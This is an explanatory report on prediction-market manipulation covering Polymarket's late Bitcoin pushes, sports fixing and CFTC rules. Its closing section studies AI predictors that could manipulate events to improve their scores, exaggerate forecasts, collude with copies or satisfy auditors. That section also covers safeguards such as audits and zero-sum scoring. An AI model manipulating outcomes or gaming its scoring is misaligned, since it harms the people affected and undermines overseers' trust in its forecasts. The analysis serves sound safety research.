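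|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Choosing manipulators by their profits is the weakest step in the study. Dai and colleagues point out that the 821 accounts only broke even in normal rounds. Lucky traders would have done the same, because the rule selects accounts only for winning in flagged rounds. The rule also counts manipulators whose attempts to move the price failed as retail traders, so the $7.6 million may include some manipulators' losses.

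Xakep's *Трейдеры «выкачивают» миллионы из Polymarket* (2026) notes that the study could not establish whether the people who placed the Binance orders also held the winning contracts. Some of the 821 accounts may have belonged to traders who noticed the pattern and bet on it without buying any Bitcoin.

The manipulators' total profit ranges from $4.1 million to $10.0 million with stricter or looser cut-offs, but every version still selects accounts for being profitable. A fairer test would choose accounts by their profits in the first month and follow them through the second. Data from after August, when the late pushes had largely stopped, allow a rougher test. Dai and colleagues applied the same profit rule to the rounds from that period with the most lopsided Bitcoin trading in their last minute, and it still picked out 184 accounts with $1.1 million of profit. Luck and ordinary skill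 may therefore explain part of the $8.2 million, but probably not most of it.

### Why hedging is an unlikely explanation

A market maker who has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so the late Bitcoin buying might be meant to offset that loss. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation partly because of the timing of the buying. In flagged rounds with an upward push, market makers sold "up" contracts steadily, but net Bitcoin buying stayed near zero until the last minute. About $1.7 million of it came in the last ten seconds.

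They also argue that hedging can't explain the late trading that overturned many nearly settled contracts, because such contracts hardly respond to Bitcoin's price and so leave nothing to hedge. This argument is convincing for a contract priced at $0.99 but less so for one at $0.90. If Bitcoin's next moves follow a normal distribution, a $0.90 contract is 44% as sensitive to Bitcoin's price as a $0.50 contract, compared with 7% for a $0.99 contract.

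Cost is a better reason to doubt hedging. By the last ten seconds, the market makers had together sold about 1,350 contracts, so they could lose at most about $1,400. If Bitcoin typically moves by 0.02% in ten seconds, a textbook hedge for that many contracts at even odds would require about $2.7 million of Bitcoin. Trading costs of 0.02% each way would come to more than $1,000, so few market makers would think the hedge worthwhile.

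### Easier to trade, but less informative

In the study's model, manipulation makes Bitcoin easier to trade but makes its price less informative. A Bitcoin dealer raises his price after each purchase because the buyer may know something he doesn't. If some late buyers only want to win a contract, a purchase is weaker evidence that Bitcoin is worth more, so he raises the price by less. Buyers get a better deal, but the price reflects less of what informed traders know.

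In one example, Bitcoin's true value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and 30% of ordinary orders come from someone who knows which. The contract settles on the dealer's final estimate of that value, with a small random error. An early Bitcoin sale lowers the estimate from zero to −0.30. Without manipulators, a late Bitcoin purchase would bring it back to zero and make "up" an even bet. The model's formulas imply that manipulators make about 4% of contract purchases in this example, so the dealer gives the late Bitcoin purchase less weight. His estimate rises only to about −0.03, and "up" has a 37% chance of paying.

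On average across all sequences of orders, an ordinary buyer pays $0.50 for a contract worth $0.47. The contract is worth more to the manipulator because she can make the late purchase herself.

The Binance data fit the liquidity prediction. Dealers there had about 19% more Bitcoin on offer close to the market price at the end of near-even rounds than at the end of other rounds. The model fits market makers on Polymarket less well. It predicts that they gain from manipulation, but they lost money in flagged rounds and cut their offers by about 64% at the end of near-even rounds.

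In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator can improve prices because more traders can choose to become informed. This paper's model keeps the share of informed traders fixed, which is reasonable when a push lasts ten seconds and nobody has time to do research. The harm to Bitcoin's price is also brief, so someone who holds Bitcoin for a day would hardly notice it.

### The switch to an average price

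Traders had complained about late pushes before the study appeared. Xakep reports that one analyst described the tactic in May, and that a Polymarket developer replied only that the team was looking into it. Bloomberg covered the study on 15 July. On 30 July, Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on average prices, saying it wanted to protect the integrity of its markets. In August it set aside $1 million to reward traders who kept offers open during the change. The five-minute contract moved to a 30-second average on 7 August and a 60-second average on 14 August.

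Under a 60-second average, pushing the price for only the last ten seconds has a sixth of its former effect. To raise the settlement price by 0.03%, a trader must raise Bitcoin's price by 0.18% for ten seconds, or by 0.03% for the whole minute while other people sell to her.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before 7 August with the 79 days from 14 August. Late order flow fell from 30% above its 2025 level to 13% above, and near-even rounds no longer had a larger jump than the others. Before the change, sides priced at $0.90 or more lost 27% of the time when flagged trading went against them, compared with 0.7% in normal rounds. Afterwards, they lost 2.5% and 2.0% of the time, respectively, using prices from a minute before the end.

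The change in profits is larger but less reliable. Under the same profit rule, 921 accounts made $7.4 million in flagged rounds during the earlier 79 days and $8,000 during the later 79. Profits would also have fallen sharply if those accounts had just been lucky, and only 323 of them were still trading. The evidence from Bitcoin trading and from overturned bets is stronger because it doesn't depend on choosing past winners. Publicity may have frightened some traders away, but that would not explain why the remaining late pushes stopped changing results.

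A manipulator could respond by pushing Bitcoin's price throughout the final minute. Some Bitcoin trading moved to earlier in that minute, but this earlier trading was no heavier in near-even rounds, where a push would be most useful. When Bitcoin trading over the whole minute went heavily against a side priced at $0.90 or more, that side lost 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% in normal rounds. News could also explain those upsets, and winners' total gains were about the same as in normal rounds.

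### How far the findings apply

The same weakness can affect any contract that settles on a price traders can move cheaply for a few seconds. Some exchanges already settle on an average instead of the price at a single moment. MGR Online's *กลุ่มทุนลึกลับป่วน Polymarket ปั่นราคาบิทคอยน์ ฟันกำไร 8.2 ล้านดอลลาร์ ก่อนดีลระดมทุน 2 หมื่นล้าน* (2026) says that Kalshi used a 60-second average from the start, and the hourly contracts of CME Group, a large futures exchange, average prices over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Averaging makes manipulation more expensive but not impossible, so larger bets may need longer averages. But Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine* points out that too long a window may include price moves outside the moment people thought they were betting on.

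The study provides little evidence about how often people fix events that they can't influence by trading, such as a library's opening time. Averaging could help where a contract depends on a repeated measurement, but not where it depends on a single pitch or a politician's decision to attend a speech. For instance, if a weather contract used a day's average from several stations, someone who warmed one thermometer for a few minutes would have much less influence over the result.

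## Rules on who may bet, how much and on what

Polymarket's switch to average prices made it largely useless to push Bitcoin's price just before a market settled, but most events have nothing to average. For these events, exchanges, bookmakers and sports bodies restrict who may bet, how much they may stake or what they may bet on. There seems to be no before-and-after study of any of these restrictions, or of ISDA's changes to default swaps, like the one of Polymarket's switch. The evidence comes mainly from individual cases, which show how people broke or avoided a rule but not how many people it deterred.

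### Barring people who can change the result

Under baseball's Rule 21, a player who bets on a game in which he has a duty to perform faces a lifetime ban, or a one-year ban if he bets on other baseball games. The league banned infielder Tucupita Marcano for life in June 2024 after a licensed bookmaker alerted it. He had placed 387 baseball bets worth more than $150,000, including some on Pittsburgh Pirates games while he was on the team but injured. The league found no sign that he had influenced a game, and he won only 4.3% of his bets on major-league baseball.

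A bet made in good faith can later give a player a reason to interfere, which helps justify a lifetime ban even though it may seem harsh for a player who fixed nothing. A betting ban is also easier to enforce than a rule against fixing. Kalshi's ban has the same advantage because it covers anyone with influence over an event, whether or not they use it.

Athletes can get around a betting ban by using someone else's account. The NBA found that Jontay Porter had placed at least 13 bets on NBA games through an associate's account, apart from the bets that others made on his statistics. In the Philadelphia and Cleveland cases, prosecutors say that the players took bribes and that the people who paid them placed the bets. A betting ban adds little in such cases, because bribery is already a crime.

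Needing a partner makes manipulation less profitable. The site manager who could make $7,000 by opening a library on time would have to share the profit with whoever held the contracts for her. If they split it equally and she faces a $50,000 fine, she would expect to lose money once her chance of being caught passes 7%, compared with 14% if she kept all the profit. The partner could also testify against her, and messages between them could be used as evidence.

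### Checking who the traders are

An exchange can enforce a ban only if it can identify the people banned. In American sport, a service called ProhiBet compares encrypted lists of athletes and staff with bookmakers' customer lists, so neither side has to reveal its full list to the other. This works when a league or university knows exactly whom to exclude, but nobody keeps an equivalent list of the people who could influence a company's earnings call or the date of a military operation.

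On 23 November 2026, the CFTC adopted a rule that moves many event contracts to the reporting system it uses for futures. That system lets the CFTC add up one trader's holdings across exchanges, which no single exchange can do. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that the rule applies from 29 January 2027 and makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities. According to the National Law Review, the requirements start at different times, the last of them a year after the rule's publication.

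If an exchange knew its traders' employers as well as their names, it could stop a Coinbase employee from betting on what the company's chief executive will say. American stockbrokers already have to ask customers for their employer's name. The exchange still could not easily identify the employee's flatmate, or a contractor who had left the company the week before.

Many people trade on these exchanges directly, without a broker to vet them. On 3 December 2026, the CFTC proposed giving these traders the protections that brokers' customers have. According to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026), the proposal also addresses gaps in anti-money-laundering checks. Those checks could make it harder to open accounts under false names, though they would not stop someone from trading through a friend's account.

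### What a market loses when insiders leave

People who can influence an event often know the most about it. In Manifold's markets on personal goals, banning them from trading would have removed the trades responsible for 38% of the price's eventual movement towards the result. Other traders might have discovered some of the same information, but probably later.

Barring insiders from trading makes prices less informative, especially when hardly anyone else knows anything about the outcome. The CFTC treats this as a reason not to list a contract. Its June 2026 proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, argues that prices are unlikely to be informative if the only people with insight may not legally trade. Its examples are contracts on where a military attack will occur and on which calls a referee will make in a particular game.

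Exchanges also have to decide how much influence over an outcome should disqualify someone from trading on it. A ban on anyone with any influence, applied literally, would stop every voter from trading on an election. A ban covering only candidates and their paid staff would miss a large donor who could persuade a candidate to withdraw.

### How much a cap can prevent

A trader who stakes S dollars at price p buys S/p contracts. If they pay out, she gains

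S(1 − p)/p.

A cap on the stake therefore allows much larger winnings on unlikely events. The table applies a $200 cap to someone who has bribed a player with $5,000 and is certain of the result.

| Price | Most that one $200 bet can gain | Bets needed to gain more than $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $3,800 | 2 |
| $0.10 | $1,800 | 3 |
| $0.25 | $600 | 9 |
| $0.50 | $200 | 26 |
| $0.90 | $22 | 226 |

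Baseball adopted a cap of this size in November 2025, after prosecutors charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz. Major League Baseball announced that bookmakers with more than 98% of the legal American market would accept no more than $200 on a single pitch and would exclude such bets from parlays. The parlay rule matters because a $200 parlay of four even-money bets could win $3,000.

The cap would have made the alleged scheme much harder to carry out. At even odds, the bettors would have needed 50 winning bets to cover the $10,000 allegedly promised for Ortiz's first pitch. Ten people with accounts at six bookmakers each could still have placed 60 bets, but each bookmaker would have seen ten maximum bets on the same pitch. All the pitches in the case were thrown before the cap existed, so the trial evidence can't show whether it works.

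A limit on the number of contracts protects better than a limit on the stake, because a trader who holds N contracts cannot gain more than N dollars. A limit of 2,000 contracts, for example, would make the site manager's library scheme unprofitable. No practical limit helps when the event costs almost nothing to arrange, as when Brian Armstrong read out five words at the end of an earnings call.

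The academic Iowa Electronic Markets let each trader invest up to $500. PredictIt, a political exchange that began as a university research project, allowed $850 on each contract until 2025 and then $3,500. The markets adopted these limits so that they could operate without full CFTC regulation, not to test whether caps prevent manipulation. Such limits would have stopped anyone from losing millions of dollars on Mitt Romney, as one Intrade trader did in 2012, but they also restrict traders who want to correct a wrong price. On PredictIt, the prices of all the candidates in a race often added up to well over $1, though only one could win. The site's fees also discouraged traders from correcting this.

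### Contracts that nobody can easily fix

American law requires an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The word "readily" means that a contract needn't be impossible to manipulate. The exchange can itself certify that a contract complies and start trading the next business day, unless the CFTC intervenes.

In a wheat market, the exchange can estimate how much grain sellers could deliver. CFTC guidance suggests that no trader should be able to hold contracts on more than a quarter of that amount as delivery approaches. An event contract has no deliverable supply to measure, so the nearest equivalent would be to estimate how many people can determine the result, what it would cost them, and how much they could win.

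The CFTC's June proposal adds a separate review of whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. The review applies to contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, which includes sport. The CFTC divided sports contracts roughly as follows.

| What the contract depends on | CFTC's proposed view | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores, winning margins, progress in a tournament, or statistics over a game or season | Unlikely to be contrary to the public interest | Many actions contribute to the result, and cheating would look unusual |
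| A particular player's injury | Likely to be contrary | Bettors could profit from harming the player, and diagnoses are confidential |
| A referee's decisions | Likely to be contrary | A few officials decide, and bettors might approach them |
| A single pitch, shot, play or foul | Likely to be contrary | One player or coach can determine the result |
| A fight between players | Likely to be contrary | Players and bettors would have a reason to provoke one |
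| School sport | Likely to be contrary | Monitoring is weak and records are less reliable |

It makes a similar distinction for crime. A contract on a region's crime rate over a long period might be acceptable, because one bettor can do little to change the rate, but a contract on a specific crime could pay someone to commit it.

### Where the CFTC's categories fit the record badly

The alleged pitch-rigging in Cleveland and the no-balls at Lord's support the CFTC's case against bets on single plays. But the contracts it favours include the kinds of bet behind most of the American basketball cases, such as bets on winning margins, which the Philadelphia fixers arranged. Porter kept his statistics low just by leaving games early, although the CFTC considers a player's totals safe because no single act determines them.

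The CFTC also expects surveillance to detect such fixes, since a player who cheats will play differently from usual. Surveillance worked in Porter's case, where the bookmaker froze an $80,000 bet. The argument is less convincing when a basketball underdog loses by a few more points than expected. A tennis player can also guarantee her own defeat without accomplices, and one bad match is weak evidence that she meant to lose.

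The ban on injury contracts has a similar gap, because it covers only contracts that settle solely on an injury. A contract that pays if a star player scores fewer than 20 points also pays if someone injures him and he leaves the game before reaching 20.

There is still a reasonable case for treating bets on final results more leniently than bets on single pitches. Final results usually cost more to fix, and bettors who study the teams can help predict them. Barring every contract that one player might influence would also remove much of sports betting.

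The National Basketball Association has tried a more targeted restriction. After Porter's case, its betting partners stopped offering bets on low totals for players on short-term or two-way contracts (which divide a player's time between the main team and its development team). Porter was one of these players, who earn the least. People can still bet that such a player will do well, but not that he will do badly, much like the aligned payment rules for forecasters. The rule would not have covered Terry Rozier, who earned more than $20 million a year, or the game in which Malik Beasley allegedly chased an extra rebound.

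### The final rule and what remains outside it

On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule with the same title as the June proposal. It amends Regulation 40.11, which governs the public-interest review, and adds a new Appendix F. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported that the press release did not describe the provisions. The announcement therefore did not show whether the CFTC had kept the categories it proposed in June.

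Under the June version, the review would miss many contracts whose outcome one person can decide. According to National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Event Contracts on Prediction Markets*, gaming would mean an activity with rules, usually for recreation or entertainment, whose outcome depends on luck, skill or athletic ability. Elections and award contests would not count. It seems that George Santos's attendance at a speech and the words Armstrong chose to read out would not count either. Contracts on those last two events fit Macey and Enriques's definition of corruption-prone, because someone who might trade on the event can materially influence it. Under the CFTC's approach, the main check on the design of these contracts would be the exchange's own duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate.

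Another weakness is that the review could take too long. The CFTC would have 90 days to complete a review, and if the agency issued no order, the contract could be listed or continue trading. The consultancy KPMG's *Prediction Markets* notes that people might trade a contract before the CFTC found it contrary to the public interest. A contract on tonight's game would settle long before the review ended, so the review can prevent harm only if exchanges apply what they learn from one decision to similar contracts.

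The CFTC would also see less reason to ban a contract if traders were likely to move to a less regulated foreign site. That is a real risk, as Gannon Van Dyke allegedly bet on Maduro on a platform that had not registered with the CFTC. But this argument against a ban is strongest for the contracts people most want to trade, which are also the ones on which a fixer can win the most.

### Exchanges, leagues and states

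The exchanges and the CFTC agree that federal law governs event contracts. State governments say that the exchanges run unlicensed gambling, which lets minors take part and avoids state taxes, according to The Block. Tribal organisations object that the exchanges bypass their gaming agreements with the states. National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and "Casino-Style Gambling Products"* reports that one federal appeals court found that sports contracts were likely swaps, which the CFTC regulates, while two others found that they likely were not.

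The dispute affects which safeguards apply. In 2024, Ohio, Maryland, Vermont and Louisiana stopped bookmakers from taking bets on individual college players' statistics. In its June proposal, the CFTC treats bets on college players' statistics over a game as acceptable. If federal law prevails, an exchange could offer these bets in Ohio even though the state's bookmakers may not. A CFTC rule against bets on single pitches would not bind state-licensed bookmakers, because the agency excluded their ordinary bets from its definition of a swap in October 2026.

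Sports bodies have taken different positions. The National Hockey League signed licensing deals with Kalshi and Polymarket in October 2025. In January 2026, Charlie Baker, president of the National Collegiate Athletic Association, asked the CFTC to suspend trading on college sport until exchanges had stronger safeguards. The players' unions in American football, baseball, basketball, ice hockey and soccer jointly asked the CFTC to ban contracts on injuries, partly because these involve private medical information. Marquez (2026) reported in *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue* that gaming and financial interests fiercely opposed the CFTC's June proposal.

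### Britain and France

British law relies more on punishing abuse than on approving contracts in advance. Under the Gambling Act 2005, cheating at gambling is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, whether or not the cheat wins. Licensed bookmakers must report suspicious bets to the Gambling Commission, which can cancel bets it considers unfair. In April 2025, the Commission charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, including Craig Williams, who had been an aide to Rishi Sunak when Sunak was prime minister. The charges concern the use of confidential information rather than manipulation of the outcome, since only Sunak could choose the date.

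The Football Association, which governs the sport in England, has banned players and staff at the higher levels from betting on football anywhere in the world since 2014. In 2023, it suspended the striker Ivan Toney for eight months because he had broken its betting rules 232 times. He had bet 13 times that a club that employed him would lose, but he did not play in any of those matches. As with Marcano, there was no evidence that he had fixed a match.

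France restricts what people can bet on more tightly than the United States does. Its gambling regulator consults the sports federations, then lists the competitions and types of result on which bookmakers may take bets. French bookmakers can offer only the types of bet on that list, whereas an American exchange can offer a contract unless the CFTC stops it. French law also lets federations check, through the regulator, whether their players have bet on their own sport.

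An approved list can include bets that are easy to fix. In 2012 the handball club Montpellier, which had already secured the French title, was losing to a weaker team at half-time. Players' partners and friends had staked about €88,000 on that half-time result, mostly in cash at betting shops, and won roughly €250,000. A check of the players' own accounts would not have found those bets. The national lottery company noticed them because so few people normally bet on the half-time score of a handball match. A court later convicted several of the players and their partners of fraud.

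## What the record implies for AI predictors scored on outcomes

Fines, bans and stake limits deter people who have something else to lose, which may not be true of an outcome-scored predictor (an AI system trained or rewarded by comparing its forecasts with what happened). If such a system can affect events, it may gain by making them fit its forecasts. This is the objection to some researchers' proposal to restrict very capable systems to forecasting, on the theory that such "oracles" would be safer than systems that pursue goals.

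In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) apply this objection to systems that can influence outcomes only through their forecasts. If investors trust an AI's prediction of share prices, publishing it can move the prices. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses "performative prediction" for any case in which making a prediction can change reality, intentionally or not.

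Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, compare giving human forecasters the right incentives to aligning AI. A platform may choose the wrong goal, turn the right goal into a bad score, or attract forecasters who care about something other than the score. The paper is about distorted forecasts rather than altered events. Its closest example to altering events is an Ebola forecast, where different predictions may provoke different responses and the most accurate one may not be the one that saves the most lives. Sempere and Lawsen say the comparison is limited because platforms offer incentives to people who already have goals, whereas developers train an AI system from scratch.

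### A score is not a bet

Someone who holds contracts on an event gains only if it happens. A predictor gains from certainty in either direction. Under the logarithmic rule, its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. An honest forecast of a 50% chance has an expected score of ln 0.5, or −0.693. At a 99% chance, the expected score is

0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 = −0.056,

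and it is the same at 1%. A predictor that could push a toss-up to either extreme before reporting would gain about 0.637 both ways, so it would score best by taking the cheaper direction, which is often sabotage.

Bettors and predictors also gain most from manipulating different events. Long shots earn a bettor the most per dollar, but making a 10% event certain improves a predictor's log score by only 0.325, less than half the gain from making a toss-up certain. A bettor can also increase the gain by buying more contracts, whereas the predictor's designer fixes how much each forecast counts. Once its forecast is final, though, the predictor usually scores better if one particular result occurs, just as a bettor profits from one result.

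### When the forecast changes the event

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it still matches the forecaster's belief after people have reacted to it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

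If the predictor announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the actual chance matches the announcement. But the highest expected log score, −0.25, comes from announcing about 97%, which raises the actual chance to about 94%. The best low forecast, between 5% and 6%, scores −0.30. In this example, no announcement can bring the chance of a run below about 8%, so the predictor can bring about a near-certain run more easily than near-certain calm.

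Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases of this kind, even when only one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the honest forecast almost never scores best. A slight exaggeration reduces accuracy very little, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from influencing the event grows in direct proportion to the error.

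Suppose each percentage point added to a forecast raises the event's true chance by 0.2 points, and the honest forecast is 87.5%. Under the quadratic rule, which pays up to $1, the honest forecast earns 89.1 cents on average. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 90% and earns 90 cents on average. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors.

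For questions with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the rule must penalise the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which would make it hard to use in training. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even the two-outcome rule rewards some honest forecasts more than others, so it might still favour the run on the bank.

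### Whether a trained predictor pursues its score

The human cases show what agents who pursue an incentive can do, but not that a trained predictor pursues its score. A fixer knows about the money and plans how to get it. Training adjusts a model until its forecasts improve, and the resulting model need not contain any plan for scoring well.

Whether a model learns to influence outcomes depends heavily on how developers train it. When it learns from past events, its outputs can't change the answers, so training never rewards influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a model that keeps learning after people start to use its forecasts. If each update treats the latest outcomes as given and only moves the forecast towards them, the model settles on an honest forecast under suitable conditions. Where there are several honest forecasts, the one it reaches depends on its starting point,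 not on the score.

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could still come to manipulate events:

- It may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or customers may keep the systems that score best and drop the others, which favours manipulation even if nobody notices it.
- A system trained only on past data may behave in unexpected ways once its forecasts can affect events.
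- Developers may build powerful systems by some method other than the usual small corrections.

Human forecasting shows how the second could work. Several platforms averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question stayed open, which gave early forecasts too much weight if the event happened soon. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that someone who saw a 10% chance of an event within two weeks, on a question that would otherwise stay open for a year, did best by reporting 74%. Early forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office were too high, which is consistent with this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that the forecasters did this deliberately. The forecasters may have learned it from their scores, or those who happened to forecast this way may have risen in the rankings.

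### How an AI predictor differs from a human fixer

If a predictor did pursue its score, its developers would largely determine how it could act. A model that outputs only probabilities can affect events only through the people who read them, but one with email, a web browser and a budget could write to a candidate or pay someone to spread a rumour. Developers can withhold these tools, whereas a sports league can't remove a pitcher's ability to throw badly on purpose.

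Fixing a single outcome helps a predictor less when it is scored on many questions. If the score is an average over a million questions, making one toss-up certain raises it by less than a millionth of a point. An action that made many events more predictable at once would raise the score much more. Human fixers leave evidence when they recruit partners. But copies of one model, given the same information, might all make the same choice without exchanging messages, somewhat like Alice and Bob in Chakraborty and Das's game.

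Each act of manipulation may also cost an AI predictor very little. Having to pay a $10,000 bribe makes most small schemes unprofitable, but an automated message can cost a fraction of a cent to send. A model has no career to lose, and although its developer can retrain or withdraw it, that deters only a model that anticipates this and acts to avoid it. Many people don't manipulate outcomes even when they could profit, as seems to be true of most Manifold users who bet on their own goals. Developers may be able to train similar restraint into a model, but we can't tell from the human record how well that would work.

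Unusual bets exposed Jontay Porter's associates, but an AI predictor is scored without placing bets, which makes manipulation harder to detect. Detection is easier in another respect, because developers can record everything the predictor does and, unlike with a baseball game, run it again from the same starting point with the score removed.

### Human safeguards and their AI counterparts

Most of the safeguards for betting markets have a rough equivalent for AI predictors.

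| Safeguard for people | Counterpart for an AI predictor | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bar people who can influence the event | Withhold tools, and hide the forecast from anyone who could affect the event | A forecast that nobody may act on has little use |
| Cap the stake | Limit the score available on each question | A small reward can still guide behaviour if nothing outweighs it |
| Refuse contracts that one person can decide | Leave out questions that a message or a published forecast could settle | Many useful questions concern human decisions |
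| Settle on an average price | Ask about averages over many days or events | One-off events have no average, and one action may shift all the events |
| Pay a bonus for the good outcome | Add a reward for good outcomes to the accuracy score | The designer has to define a good outcome completely |

Caps on rewards may transfer least well to AI predictors. A small prize gives the manager of a building site little reason to manipulate the outcome, because she weighs it against the cost of night shifts and the risk of a fine. If training rewards a model only for its score, dividing every score by 100 doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. A cap helps only if something else counts against manipulation, such as a penalty for using tools without permission.

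Shi and colleagues' bonus for good outcomes would give the system a reason to bring about whatever the designer defined as good. But part of the appeal of an oracle was that nobody would have to write down everything people value. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on oracles instead tried to remove the forecast's influence, for example by asking about a world the forecast could not affect.

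### Chan's flat payment with audits

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers two ways a forecast can change the chance of an event. Under "drift", the true chance moves towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation buy early and push up prices. Under "reversion", a confident forecast moves the chance back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. Unless the event was a toss-up or certain to begin with, strictly proper scoring rules fail by rewarding exaggeration under drift and caution under reversion.

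Chan then adds an audit, with an expected penalty that grows with the gap between the forecast and the original probability p. Under drift and the quadratic rule, the best forecast is

p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

if it lies between 0 and 1. Here α is the forecast's influence and k measures the severity of the audit, which must be high enough to keep the denominator positive. If p is 70% and α is 0.2, a forecaster who faces no audit does best by reporting 76.7%. With k at 10, the best report is 70.7%. Harsher audits reduce the distortion but never quite remove it.

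Chan proposes replacing the accuracy score with a fixed payment, minus the audit penalty. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from the outcome and does best by reporting p. This resembles a salary with the threat of dismissal, and no ordinary betting market pays people this way. But the auditor needs an independent way to judge the original probability, and if that were easy, the principal would have little need for the forecaster. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty during training, but that would train the model to satisfy the auditor, who may be wrong.

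### Hudson's zero-sum competition

Hudson starts from forecasts that people use to make decisions. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so the hospital withholds the extra care and 90% of these patients die.

The hospital could instead ask for a forecast for each choice before deciding, but it can test only the forecast for the choice it makes. A predictor could report 90% without extra care and falsely report an even higher figure with it. If the hospital then decided against extra care, nobody would discover that the second figure was wrong.

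Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and give each its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that honest forecasting by every predictor is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain if it alone changes its forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasts for that action are honest.

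Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. Under the log rule, a lone predictor's expected score is −0.693 if it reports honestly and the principal takes the first action. If it reports only a 20% chance for the first action, the principal takes the second, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.562. With an honest rival, the lie fails because the principal believes the rival's 50% and still takes the first action. The dishonest predictor's expected score is then 0.223 lower than its rival's. Making the outcome more predictable would not give it an advantage, since both scores would rise equally.

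The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one of them understood the second action much better than its rival, it could gain by steering the decision toward that action. Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary predictors, whose training rewarded influence over the decision, became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and her results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

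Predictors could also collude. If two predictors tell the same lie, each scores zero, as they would if both were honest. The lie is not an equilibrium because either could gain by deviating, but two copies of one model may never act differently. Hudson notes that with three or more predictors, a coalition can profit by exposing a liar. That doesn't help if all the predictors collude.

The method also does not prevent predictors from manipulating outcomes by other means, such as emails, payments or threats. Hudson's proof covers only influence through the decision-maker's choice. Suppose two predictors know that an event has a 50% chance, and one of them secretly raises the chance to 99% and reports that figure. If the other still reports 50%, the manipulator expects to gain 0.637 at its rival's expense.

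### AI traders in live markets

AI systems have begun to trade event contracts with real money. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its stake. The six models also began trading on Polymarket in February, where they lost an average of 1.1%. Four newer models traded for three days with simulated money only.

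These studies provide no evidence that an AI trader has changed an event to win a bet, but they gave the models little opportunity to do so. The models in Prediction Arena could trade, search the web and keep notes, but had no direct way to send messages or control other systems. They could put at most 15% of their account into one market, and Zhang and colleagues say that the trades were too small to influence prices materially. Some of the Kalshi contracts were on the rankings of AI models, which is probably the closest the traders came to betting on themselves.

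Other tests rule out influence altogether. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) let agents trade against recordings of past Kalshi markets in cryptocurrency, weather and sport, where the results are already fixed. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that traded on a live Polymarket account, but notes that large-scale training on live markets is impractical because every experiment costs real money and takes days to settle. For now, that makes trading agents less likely to learn by trial and error to influence events.

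Researchers could study the question more directly in a simulated office, where agents forecast whether a task will finish on time and can also delay it. If agents whose forecasts were scored caused more delays than unscored agents doing the same work, the scoring would be the likely cause.
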